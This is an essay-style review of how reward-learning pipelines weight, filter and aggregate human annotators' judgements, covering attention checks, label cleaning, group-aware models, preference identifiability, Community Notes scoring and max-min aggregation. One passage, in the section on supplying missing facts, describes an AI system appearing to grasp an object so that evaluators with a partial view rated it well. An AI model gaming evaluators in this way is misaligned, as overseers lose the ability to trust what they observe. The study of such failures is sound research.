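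Some methods use group membership to estimate reliability. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found a significant gap between demographic groups' labels of toxic comments on Wikipedia, and it uses each group's bias to help estimate the biases of its members. This helps when a person has given few answers, for the same reason shrinkage does. But the model assumes each comment has one true label, so it discounts newcomers from a group with different standards before they have answered anything.

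### Whom quality filters remove

Developers often remove people instead of giving them a low weight. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers selected them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' judgements, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. If everyone makes a mistake 5% of the time, someone who wants a different answer from the researchers on more than about a fifth of questions would fall below that cutoff.

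The researchers were open about this, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes such annotators as an extension of the designers' judgement. On that view, disagreement with the designers is an error by definition. But selecting annotators this way removes evidence of what the rejected candidates would have wanted, because they never label the training data. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI published the contractors' demographics for InstructGPT but not for GPT-4 or later work.

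The people who fail attention checks aren't a random sample, though these checks seem fairer because they test whether people are reading. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that used two checks. When asked to type "213" into a box, 4% of people failed, but 24% failed an item instructing them to select "strongly disagree", which was placed among statements about scientists. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of check. Failures were frequent in Brazil, India and Türkiye, and more common among younger people, men and people with less education.

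In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, 55 of 407 American students failed at least one check. Black students failed more often than others (p = 0.005), while gender and age made no detectable difference. Removing all 55 students hardly improved the data, as measured by the internal consistency of four questionnaires. Consistency changed by less than 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1, and it fell slightly for three of the four.

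In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) compared 33 people who failed attention checks with 919 who passed. The two groups differed on eight of ten psychological scales, including those for ADHD, autism and anxiety. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because random clicking produces scores near the middle of a scale, and most people score lower than that for symptoms. But people with attention difficulties plausibly do fail attention checks more often. If so, a developer who wants a chatbot to suit them would remove some of the relevant teachers by excluding people who fail.

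None of these three studies collected training data for a chatbot, but the builders of Community Alignment, a large multilingual set of chatbot comparisons, used similar checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that they removed more than 350 people for repeated failures. They also checked people in groups of 500 from the same country and language, and a group could leave the training phase only if auditors rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality. This probably caught many careless answers, but it could also penalise people who have clear preferences and explain them poorly.

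Some developers try to test how carefully annotators work without testing their opinions. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks only from posts that annotators from every country had agreed on. In the worked example, the minority and the majority would both score 95% on questions chosen this way.

### When a method calls disagreement noise

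The same problem arises in methods that look for bad labels instead of bad annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab, an automatic label checker, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the comparisons as possibly noisy. It flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, and these include both mistakes and sincere minority views.

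In *CleanRM* (October 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues use a small set of "clean" judgements to estimate a separate error rate for each answer. One of their examples compares a practical reply with an empathetic one. They say that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but they suppose that the "true preference" is for the practical reply, so people who choose empathy contribute noise. They prove that, with the right error rates, their method recovers the result of training on clean judgements, so whoever supplies those judgements decides whether choosing empathy counts as an error.

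*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, acknowledges that a minority answer may be a mistake or a matter of taste. Its method still moves both kinds of answer towards the view of the general public.

This kind of cleaning appears to help on average. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) found that removing 20% to 30% of comparisons gave the best results on automatic tests of the trained models. But the average can rise even when results get worse for a minority of users. If 90% of users gain 1.5 points and the other 10% lose 3.5, the average rises by one point.

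The best evidence about individual groups comes from classifiers rather than chatbots. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on politeness and offensiveness ratings that Pei and Jurgens had collected, then measured how well the models predicted each demographic group's ratings. Models trained on one consensus label per text, from either a majority vote or MACE, predicted politeness ratings less well than models trained on a separate label for each group, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

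On politeness, even the consensus labels gave better predictions than training on everyone's unfiltered answers. When a dataset is small or noisy, removing mistakes can help more than losing some real disagreement hurts. A more direct experiment would train one reward model on pooled answers and another on reliability-weighted answers, then compare how well they predict a minority's choices, but nobody seems to have done this.

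### One reward for people with different values

PRISM would suit that experiment because it contains the values of a varied group of people alongside their ratings of chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues fitted a β for each group and topic on PRISM but used one reward for all the groups, so their model could represent a difference in values only as a difference in β.

Suppose most groups prefer a chatbot to give its opinion on abortion, while one group consistently prefers it to stay neutral. The fitted reward will favour opinions, so the group that prefers neutrality will appear to choose the worse answer most of the time. β cannot be negative in Liu and colleagues' model, so the best fit would give this group a β near zero, which means treating people with a firm preference as if they chose at random.

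A separate β for each topic limits the damage. The group would keep its influence on questions about cooking or travel, whereas a single β would reduce its weight on every topic. But within a topic, everyone in the group gets the same β, including members who agree with the majority.

Liu and colleagues evaluated their method by the mean rating of the answers it selected. A group with unusual tastes has little effect on that mean unless the group is large, so a higher mean wouldn't reveal the problem. We can't determine from the published β's and averages whether any group on PRISM lost influence because of its values, or how much.

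### When the discount is deserved

If a question has a right answer, a group that gets it wrong should lose influence. If 20 people believe that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, their belief is no reason for a chatbot to say so. A group that really is right only 68% of the time should get the weight of 0.75. If its members share the same misconceptions, even that weight is too high, because the log-odds rule assumes their errors are independent.

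*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) makes this distinction by task. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is noise, because there is one right answer. Identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their disagreement can be informative. Kraus and Kroll add that people also make careless mistakes on subjective tasks, which is a good reason not to keep every answer.

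Stricter instructions can make a subjective task look factual. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who classified violence on television and, after much effort, got their annotators to agree. But their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer who measured reliability by agreement with those rules would have given low scores to people with a more ordinary idea of violence.

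The factual defence probably covers only a minority of disputed chatbot comparisons, since Zhang and colleagues found errors in the answers behind fewer than a quarter of the disputes they sampled. Answer keys for factual questions also need checking. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 imperfect answers to reading questions and found eight in which the participant was right and the official key was wrong.

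A discount that is justified on one kind of question can also spread to questions where it isn't. On the reading questions, Pei and Jurgens found that scores varied with age, race and education. People aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school. Some of this may reflect how much text people highlighted, since many found the right passage but selected too much of it. A learner that fits one β to both the reading and politeness questions would give a 20-year-old's view of what counts as polite less weight than a 50-year-old's. The differences in reading scores don't justify that, even if they are due entirely to reading skill.

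## Telling error from a difference in values

Reliability weighting would do minorities little harm if the learner knew which of their unusual choices were mistakes, but it can't learn this from choices alone. Suppose a teacher picks the shorter of two answers nine times in ten. The teacher may prefer short answers and occasionally slip, or may want the more accurate answer, which is usually the longer one, and usually misjudge which one that is. Both explanations predict the same choices. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity because it depends only on the product βΔ, which stays the same if β and Δ both switch sign.

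### Why choices are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that, in general, behaviour alone can't distinguish a person's errors from their values. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

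The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and three absurd ones need hardly any more than that:

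- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to record the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate. This argument is informal, and the whole result depends on a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. But the problem of the opposite reward is hard to escape, because anyone can take a sensible explanation, reverse its reward, and add a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The resulting program is barely longer and makes identical predictions.

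Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and reason from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and reason from his confident play that his hand is stronger. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. We could find out which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as a reasonable choice and we can't learn it from observation. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

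Economists have long had the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 10 situations and 3 possible actions. A person's behaviour then amounts to 20 free numbers, while by their count the rewards, beliefs and patience behind it amount to 321. Economists therefore fix some unknowns in advance. They often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer what people want. Sometimes they instead assume what people want and infer their beliefs. For example, a professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can use the player's serves to infer what the player believes about where to aim. A wrong assumption can be hard to notice because, as Rawat and Rust point out, a model may fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour when circumstances change.

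Reward learning relies on similar assumptions. A gold question resembles the tennis serve, because the goal is known and a wrong answer must reflect a lack of knowledge or care. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed explanation. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) shows that if all teachers share one reward, their choices determine the ratios between their β's without any gold questions. But if each teacher may have a different reward, a careful teacher who finds two options nearly equal looks the same as a careless one who strongly prefers one of them.

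### Groups that the developer already knows

A less drastic assumption is that people share a reward within a group. Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG on this idea. Each question i has a separate true label T for each group k, and each teacher j has a competence c, the probability that they make an effort on a given question. A teacher who makes an effort gives their group's true label. Otherwise, as in MACE, they guess according to a personal habit h. The probability of answer a is

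$$P(a) = c_j\,[a = T_{ik}] + (1-c_j)\,h_j(a)$$

where the square bracket is 1 if a is the group's true label and 0 if it isn't. The method estimates the labels and the competences together, as Dawid and Skene's method does.

In the earlier example, a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20 want different answers on 30% of questions, and everyone makes mistakes on 5%. If people who make no effort choose at random, 95% accuracy corresponds to a competence of 0.9, and NUTMEG should give everyone that score. A model that assumes one true label per question would give minority members about 0.36.

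In the simulated crowd of 150 people, NUTMEG recovered the majority's labels about as well as the older methods, and it also recovered most of the minority's. Its competence scores correlated more closely with the true values than MACE's did (0.81 versus 0.58). These figures average over all the runs, including those in which the groups disagreed about everything, so the advantage is probably smaller when disagreement is rare. The simulated people also behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, which real people won't.

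NUTMEG overestimated the rate of disagreement when the groups nearly always agreed, and underestimated it when they nearly always disagreed. An overestimate could lead a developer to mistake careless answers for evidence of different values.

Small groups are the main practical difficulty. In another simulation, people answered at random 10% of the time and the groups differed on 20% of questions. With five answers per question, NUTMEG found the minority's label 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of the crowd. For a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 answers per question to do as well, because five people drawn at random have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including no one from that minority.

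When a group hasn't answered a question, NUTMEG estimates its label from questions on which the other groups gave the same answers. With two groups that usually agree, this mostly means copying the majority. Copying is right 80% of the time in this simulation, so the 92% result is less impressive than it seems. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure each group answers enough questions, instead of buying more answers from everyone.

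The previous section's experiment on politeness and offensiveness ratings ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, leaving out groups that had given 5% of the ratings or less. The resulting models were tested on people whose ratings were not in the training data. NUTMEG's labels helped with politeness but not with offensiveness.

The politeness result doesn't show how much the competence scores contributed. The NUTMEG model had a separate output for each group, while the models trained on majority votes or on MACE's labels had one output for everyone. Some of the improvement may come from the separate outputs, so a majority vote within each group would have been a useful comparison. Ivey and colleagues suggest that offensiveness ratings don't vary systematically between groups. But Pei and Jurgens had found a racial difference in ratings of the same comments. Ivey and colleagues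 may have hidden that difference by reducing the ratings to yes or no.

NUTMEG can distinguish a careless person from a group with its own view, but it can't determine whether the group's view is a preference or a mistake. If most members of a group believe that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, the model will record this as the group's true label. It also still treats minority views within a group as errors, so someone who sincerely disagrees with most people of their own age or race will get a low competence score.

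### Groups that the learner has to find

A learner can group people by their answers instead of by demographic category, but only if it has a record of who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that without this record, a broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood can't reliably estimate how much people's rewards differ, even with unlimited data.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether the spectral weights they had used to combine votes could also separate teachers with different goals. They simulated 15 teachers who compared attempts by a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The researchers trained the robot on the average of the two rewards, stopped after 25,000 steps, and had every teacher judge 100 pairs of attempts. The weights separated the two groups, with a boundary near zero. The minority's weights were mostly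 negative, because at this stage the attempts that went further tended to be slightly lower.

After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. The teachers still wanted different things, but the attempts that went furthest now also went highest, so both groups picked the same ones. Chhan and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned to satisfy everyone. That may be right, but the two rewards would also tend to agree if some attempts ended in an early fall and scored badly on both. A learner that looks for groups only late in training could miss a conflict that returns when the robot has to trade speed against height.

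With 150 teachers, split into groups of 110 and 40, they fitted bell curves to the weights and chose the number of groups using a statistical criterion that penalises extra curves. This gave two groups at 25,000 steps but only one at 100,000. When they combined the answers separately within each of the two groups, about 1% of the minority's labels were wrong and none of the majority's were. The result is encouraging, but it took 15,000 answers to 100 questions, all from simulated teachers whose goals partly conflicted.

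When groups agree on most questions, as people judging chatbots probably do, a single weight can't identify a minority. In the 80/20 example, a minority member matches the majority's view 68% of the time. A careless majority member who is right 68% of the time would get the same weight. To tell them apart, the learner has to look at whether the dissenters agree with one another:

| Kind of teacher | Agreement with a careful majority member | Agreement with others of the same kind |
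|---|---|---|
| Careless, right 68% of the time | 66% | 56% |
| Careful, wants something else on 30% of questions | 66% | 90% |
| Careful, shares a misconception that affects 30% of questions | 66% | 90% |

For one pair of teachers, about 20 shared questions are enough to distinguish 90% from 56% with some confidence. But the last two rows are identical, so clustering cannot separate them.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) grouped the people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and learned a reward model for each group. This improved the models' win rate, which is some evidence that the groups capture real patterns in the answers. But people who overlook the same problems would be grouped together just as readily as people with the same taste.

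#### A reward for each group and a β for each person

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe models with a β for each teacher and models with a reward for each person or subgroup as separate ways of handling differences between people. Combining them is straightforward on paper. If teacher j belongs to group g, the probability of picking option 1 is

$$\sigma(\beta_j\,\theta_g\cdot z)$$

where θ now holds the reward weights of one group and z is again the difference in features. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the learner can find them by a version of EM:

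1. Start with a guess at which teachers belong together.
2. Fit a reward to each group's answers, using the current β's.
3. Fit each teacher's β under every group's reward, and calculate how probable each group makes that teacher's answers.
4. Update the group memberships, and repeat until they settle.

Suppose that on ten similar questions group 1 prefers A and group 2 prefers B, each with a reward gap of 1, and a teacher picks B nine times. If the learner had only group 1's reward, its best fit would be a β of zero, which treats the teacher as guessing. If it also has group 2's reward, it can set β to 2.2, which makes those answers about 40 times as probable. A teacher who picks B five times gets a β of zero in either group. The learner can therefore use the answers of a teacher who consistently disagrees with group 1 and discount those of a teacher who answers at random.

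When each group has its own reward, each reward has its own undetermined scale, so the learner can compare β's within a group but not between groups. It can set the average β to be the same in every group, but this assumes that the groups are equally careful. The results also depend heavily on the number of groups. If there are too few, sincere minorities look unreliable, and if each person has their own group, any consistent mistake looks like a preference. A penalty for extra groups can help prevent fitting noise, but it doesn't help the learner tell whether a pattern that many people share is a mistake.

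### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question measures carelessness without reference to anyone else's opinion. Suppose a teacher gives the answer that is right by their own lights with probability p, and slips independently each time. Their repeat rate then follows the same formula as the agreement between two equally accurate teachers:

$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A teacher with p = 90% repeats 82% of their answers, while one with p = 60% repeats only 52%. Assuming that p is at least 50%, we can also work backwards:

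$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

The ten people who judged chatbot answers again after three days repeated 68% of their judgments, which corresponds to a p of about 80%. This figure is rough because some of them switched to "about the same" and the formula allows only two choices.

In the 80/20 example, members of both groups would repeat about 90% of their answers, even though a score based on consensus puts them at 95% and 68%. The careless teacher who is right 68% of the time would repeat 56%. Telling a teacher with p = 90% from one with p = 60% takes about 18 repeated questions per teacher, compared with about 15 gold questions. Repetition is much less efficient for fine distinctions between weak teachers. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 550 repeats, compared with 180 gold questions, because the repeat rates, 58% and 52%, are so close.

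When asked the same question twice, people may remember their first answer, which makes them look more reliable than they are. A longer delay reduces this effect but also gives them time to change their minds. Teachers who often change their answers aren't always careless, since people switch more often when they hardly care which option is better. The fairest test would use questions on which the teacher's other answers imply a strong preference.

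#### What inconsistent ratings mean

In the existing PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team argues that researchers should establish whether such ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

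Researchers sorted 44 cases in which a person had scored identical text inconsistently by probable cause. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no opinion behind them, and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. In one case of an opinion formed on the spot, a person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Another 9% of the cases looked like failures to read or understand the task, and a single case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

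These percentages cover only cases the researchers had already selected as inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings in PRISM reflect no real preference. The classification also depends partly on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues define non-attitudes as responses to text that gives people no basis for a preference, such as a routine greeting, so it's unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

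They also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so they compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs they judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A gap that large is hard to defend as a considered view, but smaller ones could reflect real differences between the prompts.

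Filtering out inconsistent people can remove some of them for their values rather than their errors. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent people were, the less harmful they rated the prompts on average (a correlation of −0.65). Careless people may tend to give low ratings, but the scale also limits how inconsistent some people can be. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has less room to vary than someone who uses the middle of the scale. A filter that removes people whose ratings move by more than a fixed number of points could therefore remove a lenient minority partly because it is lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

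However, they found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. This suggests that consistency checks are less likely than consensus scores to remove particular demographic groups, though they could still remove people with particular opinions.

Asking a teacher the same question twice won't reveal an error they make both times, such as believing that Zuma is still South Africa's president. Someone who always picks the first option will repeat every answer unless the developer swaps the order of the options, and someone who passes every question to a chatbot may also be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

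### Asking for reasons, or supplying the missing facts

A teacher's persistent ignorance and a persistent preference lead to the same choices until the teacher learns something new. In the poker example, Alice's goal becomes clear once she sees Bob's cards. A developer can tell ignorance from preference in the same way, by giving the teacher the fact they may be missing and asking again.

This matters most where teachers can't see everything they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) starts from the result that unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best behaviour if a Boltzmann-rational teacher sees everything that happened. It then identifies conditions under which this guarantee fails because the teacher sees only part of what happened. The robotic hand that seemed to grasp an object is an example. Only a second camera would have exposed the teachers' mistake. They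 would have scored well on every test described so far, because they would have repeated their answers, agreed with one another and formed a single group.

People sometimes change their answers for no reason, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the first one was an error. If 32% of teachers switch when they see the same question again, and 60% switch after reading a correction, only 28 percentage points can be credited to the correction. To measure this difference, the developer needs a comparison group that answers again without new information. Some people may still switch because they guess what the developer wants to hear, so a correction that states a fact, such as "Cyril Ramaphosa became president in 2018", is safer than one that says the teacher chose the wrong answer.

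Teachers who don't switch are also hard to interpret. They may not believe the correction, or they may accept it and still prefer the answer for another reason, such as its tone. To tell these cases apart, the developer could ask teachers which answer is more accurate and, separately, which they would rather receive. The developer can check the first judgment against the facts and leave the second to the teacher.

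Asking teachers for their reasons can reveal an error that the developer hadn't thought of. In the dispute over the two summaries of the wedding-dress post, four teachers preferred the summary that attributed an invented doubt to the writer. A teacher who says "it covers more of her story" may have overlooked the doubt or decided that coverage matters more. If the developer then points out that the doubt was invented, the teacher's response should show which explanation is right. According to Ivey and colleagues, Weber-Genzel and colleagues used explanations this way in 2024 to separate errors from valid disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. Their procedure takes more work than NUTMEG because it collects an explanation from each annotator and then evaluates the explanations.

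Explanations can also mislead. People who form an opinion on the spot can probably invent a reason for it as quickly, and those who write well will seem more thoughtful than those who don't. A developer should therefore use explanations to find factual claims to check, not to grade people on how persuasive they are.

Telling error from a difference in values takes the least effort before the main data collection begins. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study in which researchers examine teachers' disagreements and ask whether clearer instructions would settle them or whether the task depends on personal judgement. During the main collection, a developer could save follow-up questions for comparisons on which careful, consistent teachers still disagree.

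### Agreement across opposed viewpoints

Some rating systems don't try to establish why people disagree, and instead look for answers that people with opposed views both accept. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes the algorithm that decides which notes to display. Its basic version predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

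$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, and i_u measures how generously the user rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings rather than from users' stated politics. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, the user tends to like the note because of its viewpoint. The term i_n measures the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint explains, and the algorithm displays the note if i_n reaches a threshold, usually 0.4 in the basic version.

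Suppose 80% of raters are in one camp, with f_u = 1, and 20% are in the other, with f_u = −1. For simplicity, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone. Ratings run from 0 to 1:

| | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Plain average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Note that both camps like | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 |

The partisan note has the higher average, but only the other note reaches the threshold.

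This result depends on where the algorithm puts the neutral point between the camps, which the ratings don't determine. If the camps were at 0.4 and −1.6 instead of 1 and −1, the formula would fit the ratings equally well, but the partisan note's i_n would be 0.44, high enough to pass. The average user would then be neutral, so the score would again reflect the majority view. As with β and the reward, the data allow several solutions, and an assumption is needed to choose one. Here the algorithm penalizes large values, five times as heavily for μ, i_u and i_n as for the viewpoint numbers, which pushes it to explain ratings by viewpoint where it can.

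The same idea can be applied to pairwise comparisons by splitting the utility gap into a part that everyone shares and a part that depends on viewpoint:

$$P(\text{teacher } j \text{ picks option 1}) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(\Delta_{\text{shared}} + f_j\,\Delta_{\text{viewpoint}})\big)$$

Each Δ is positive if it favours option 1. A careless teacher has a low β, while a careful teacher with unusual views can have a high β and an unusual f. The developer could keep the useful information from both teachers and train the system only on the shared part. With a single scale of viewpoints, though, a teacher who differs from the others in a way unrelated to that scale will still look careless.

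Training only on the shared part would also leave out things that one group values highly and the other dislikes. Broad agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An answer that repeats a falsehood both groups believe will score well, while a correct answer that one group rejects may never reach the threshold.

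## Who should count, and on which questions

Even a learner that could perfectly separate people's errors from their values would still need a rule for how much each person's answer counts, and it can't derive that rule from the answers. Political philosophers have long argued about the similar question of whether people who know more should get more votes.

### Competence and equal votes

The classic argument for trusting a crowd is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right 75% of the time, and among 101, 98% of the time. If some voters are more accurate than others, weighting each vote by the log-odds that the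 voter is right does better than a simple majority. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that any unequal weighting violates anonymity, a standard democratic requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots.

The theorem assumes that there is one right answer and that everyone is trying to find it. If 60 people want a chatbot to be brief and 40 want it to be thorough, asking more people would measure the split more precisely, but it wouldn't make brevity the right answer. Neither group is mistaken, so their votes can't be weighted by accuracy.

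Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted almost everyone to vote but feared that an electorate of mostly manual labourers would have "too low a standard of political intelligence". He proposed plural voting, which would give educated people extra votes, though never enough to outvote everyone else. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant this to last, though many interpreters have read it as a temporary measure. Mill also defended an existing privilege that let some people vote in two constituencies. He conceded that it followed wealth more than intelligence, but wanted to keep it until someone found a better test of education. A learner makes a similar compromise when it uses agreement with the majority as a stand-in for accuracy.

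The philosopher David Estlund is the best-known modern critic of such schemes. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, summarises his analysis of the case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, as three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and this knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. In Cato Unbound (2006), he argues that expertise justifies political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people can accept the claim to expertise. Even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, that would not entitle them to rule everyone else, and the same is true of economists.

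Estlund also objects that educated people may share unidentified biases, which could do more harm than their knowledge does good. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise this objection to any procedure that selects voters by their observed competence. The equivalent problem in reward learning is that teachers selected for their expertise may make correlated errors.

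According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, agrees that expertise is not a sufficient reason to hold power over others, but argues that incompetence is a reason not to hold it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that the choice between epistocracy and democracy is partly false, because a well-functioning representative democracy already puts more competent people in charge and avoids both of Estlund's objections.

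*Authority and Expertise* raises the objection that seems most relevant to a learner without an answer key. It accepts that political experts exist, but argues that their authority is justified only as a correction for other people's unreliability, and only if deferring to them doesn't create a very similar problem. A learner that identifies experts by comparing teachers with one another relies on the same unreliable answers that made it look for experts.

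This applies to some reward-learning systems more than others. A teacher with a high β doesn't rule anyone, and people who dislike a chatbot can often use another. Estlund's argument is stronger when people can't opt out, for example when a system removes their posts or assesses their claims for benefits.

### Facts for experts, ends for everyone affected

One compromise is to let experts judge facts and let everyone affected judge goals. Some questions are easy to sort this way. A pharmacist's judgment should count for more than other people's on whether two drugs interact, but not on whether a chatbot should use first names.

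Other questions mix the two. Suppose a patient with a new cancer diagnosis asks how serious it is. One answer begins with the five-year survival rate. The other, gentler answer says that outcomes vary and treatment can help, but leaves out the figure. Physicians rate the first answer 9 out of 10 for accuracy and the second 6. Patients rate the first 3 out of 10 for tone and the second 8.

Neither set of ratings determines which answer is better. The blunt answer wins by 21 to 20 if a point of accuracy is worth two points of tone, but the gentle answer wins by 14 to 12 if the two are worth the same. The result changes at about 1.7 points of tone per point of accuracy, so whoever sets this exchange rate decides the comparison. A physician asked only which answer is better will apply a personal exchange rate, and a high β will then give extra weight to the physician's values as well as their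 knowledge.

The exchange rate concerns ends, so patients should set it. But a sensible choice may depend on facts that patients don't know, such as whether people who hear the figure early make treatment decisions they later regret. The accuracy ratings aren't purely factual either, because what the patient needed determines whether leaving out the survival rate is a fault. The division therefore works better for separate questions about an answer than for whole comparisons.

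Conitzer and colleagues describe a design that could use it, in which each person explains their ranking by how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system learns to score answers on each principle separately, then learns to combine the scores. A developer could take the accuracy scores from physicians, weighting each physician by their results on gold questions, and learn the exchange rate from patients, weighting all patients equally. Patients who want different exchange rates would still disagree, but in this case the system could ask the user whether they want the figure.

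"Everyone affected" also needs a definition. Developers have mostly recruited teachers through crowdwork platforms and annotation companies, whose workers may never use the system. Conitzer and colleagues suggest recruiting representative samples, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

### From several groups to one answer

Once the learner has a reward for each group, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose 80 people like directness, 20 find it distressing, and the system must choose one of three answers to the patient:

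| Answer | Reward for the 80 | Reward for the 20 | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Frank but kind | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Soothing | 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 1 |

Averaging leads to the blunt answer, while maximising the reward of the worst-off group (max-min) leads to the frank but kind one. Compared with the blunt answer, the frank but kind one lowers the larger group's total reward by 240 units and raises the smaller group's by 100. Max-min would give the same result if the smaller group were one person in a thousand, which is hard to defend when the loss to everyone else is large.

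Max-min also requires absolute levels of reward, which comparisons can't provide. Adding 10 to all three of the smaller group's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but max-min would then pick the blunt answer. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, such as each group's reward from the system before training. Averaging needs a common scale but no zero point. If the smaller group's rewards were three times as large, averaging would pick the frank but kind answer too.

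*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) turns the rule into a training method. It sorts people into groups by their answers and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that reward. The larger of its experiments used GPT-4 to simulate users with conflicting tastes. When majority users outnumbered minority users ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. A chat model trained with max-min beat the starting model in 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. For a chat model trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one split, the figures were 56% and 45%.

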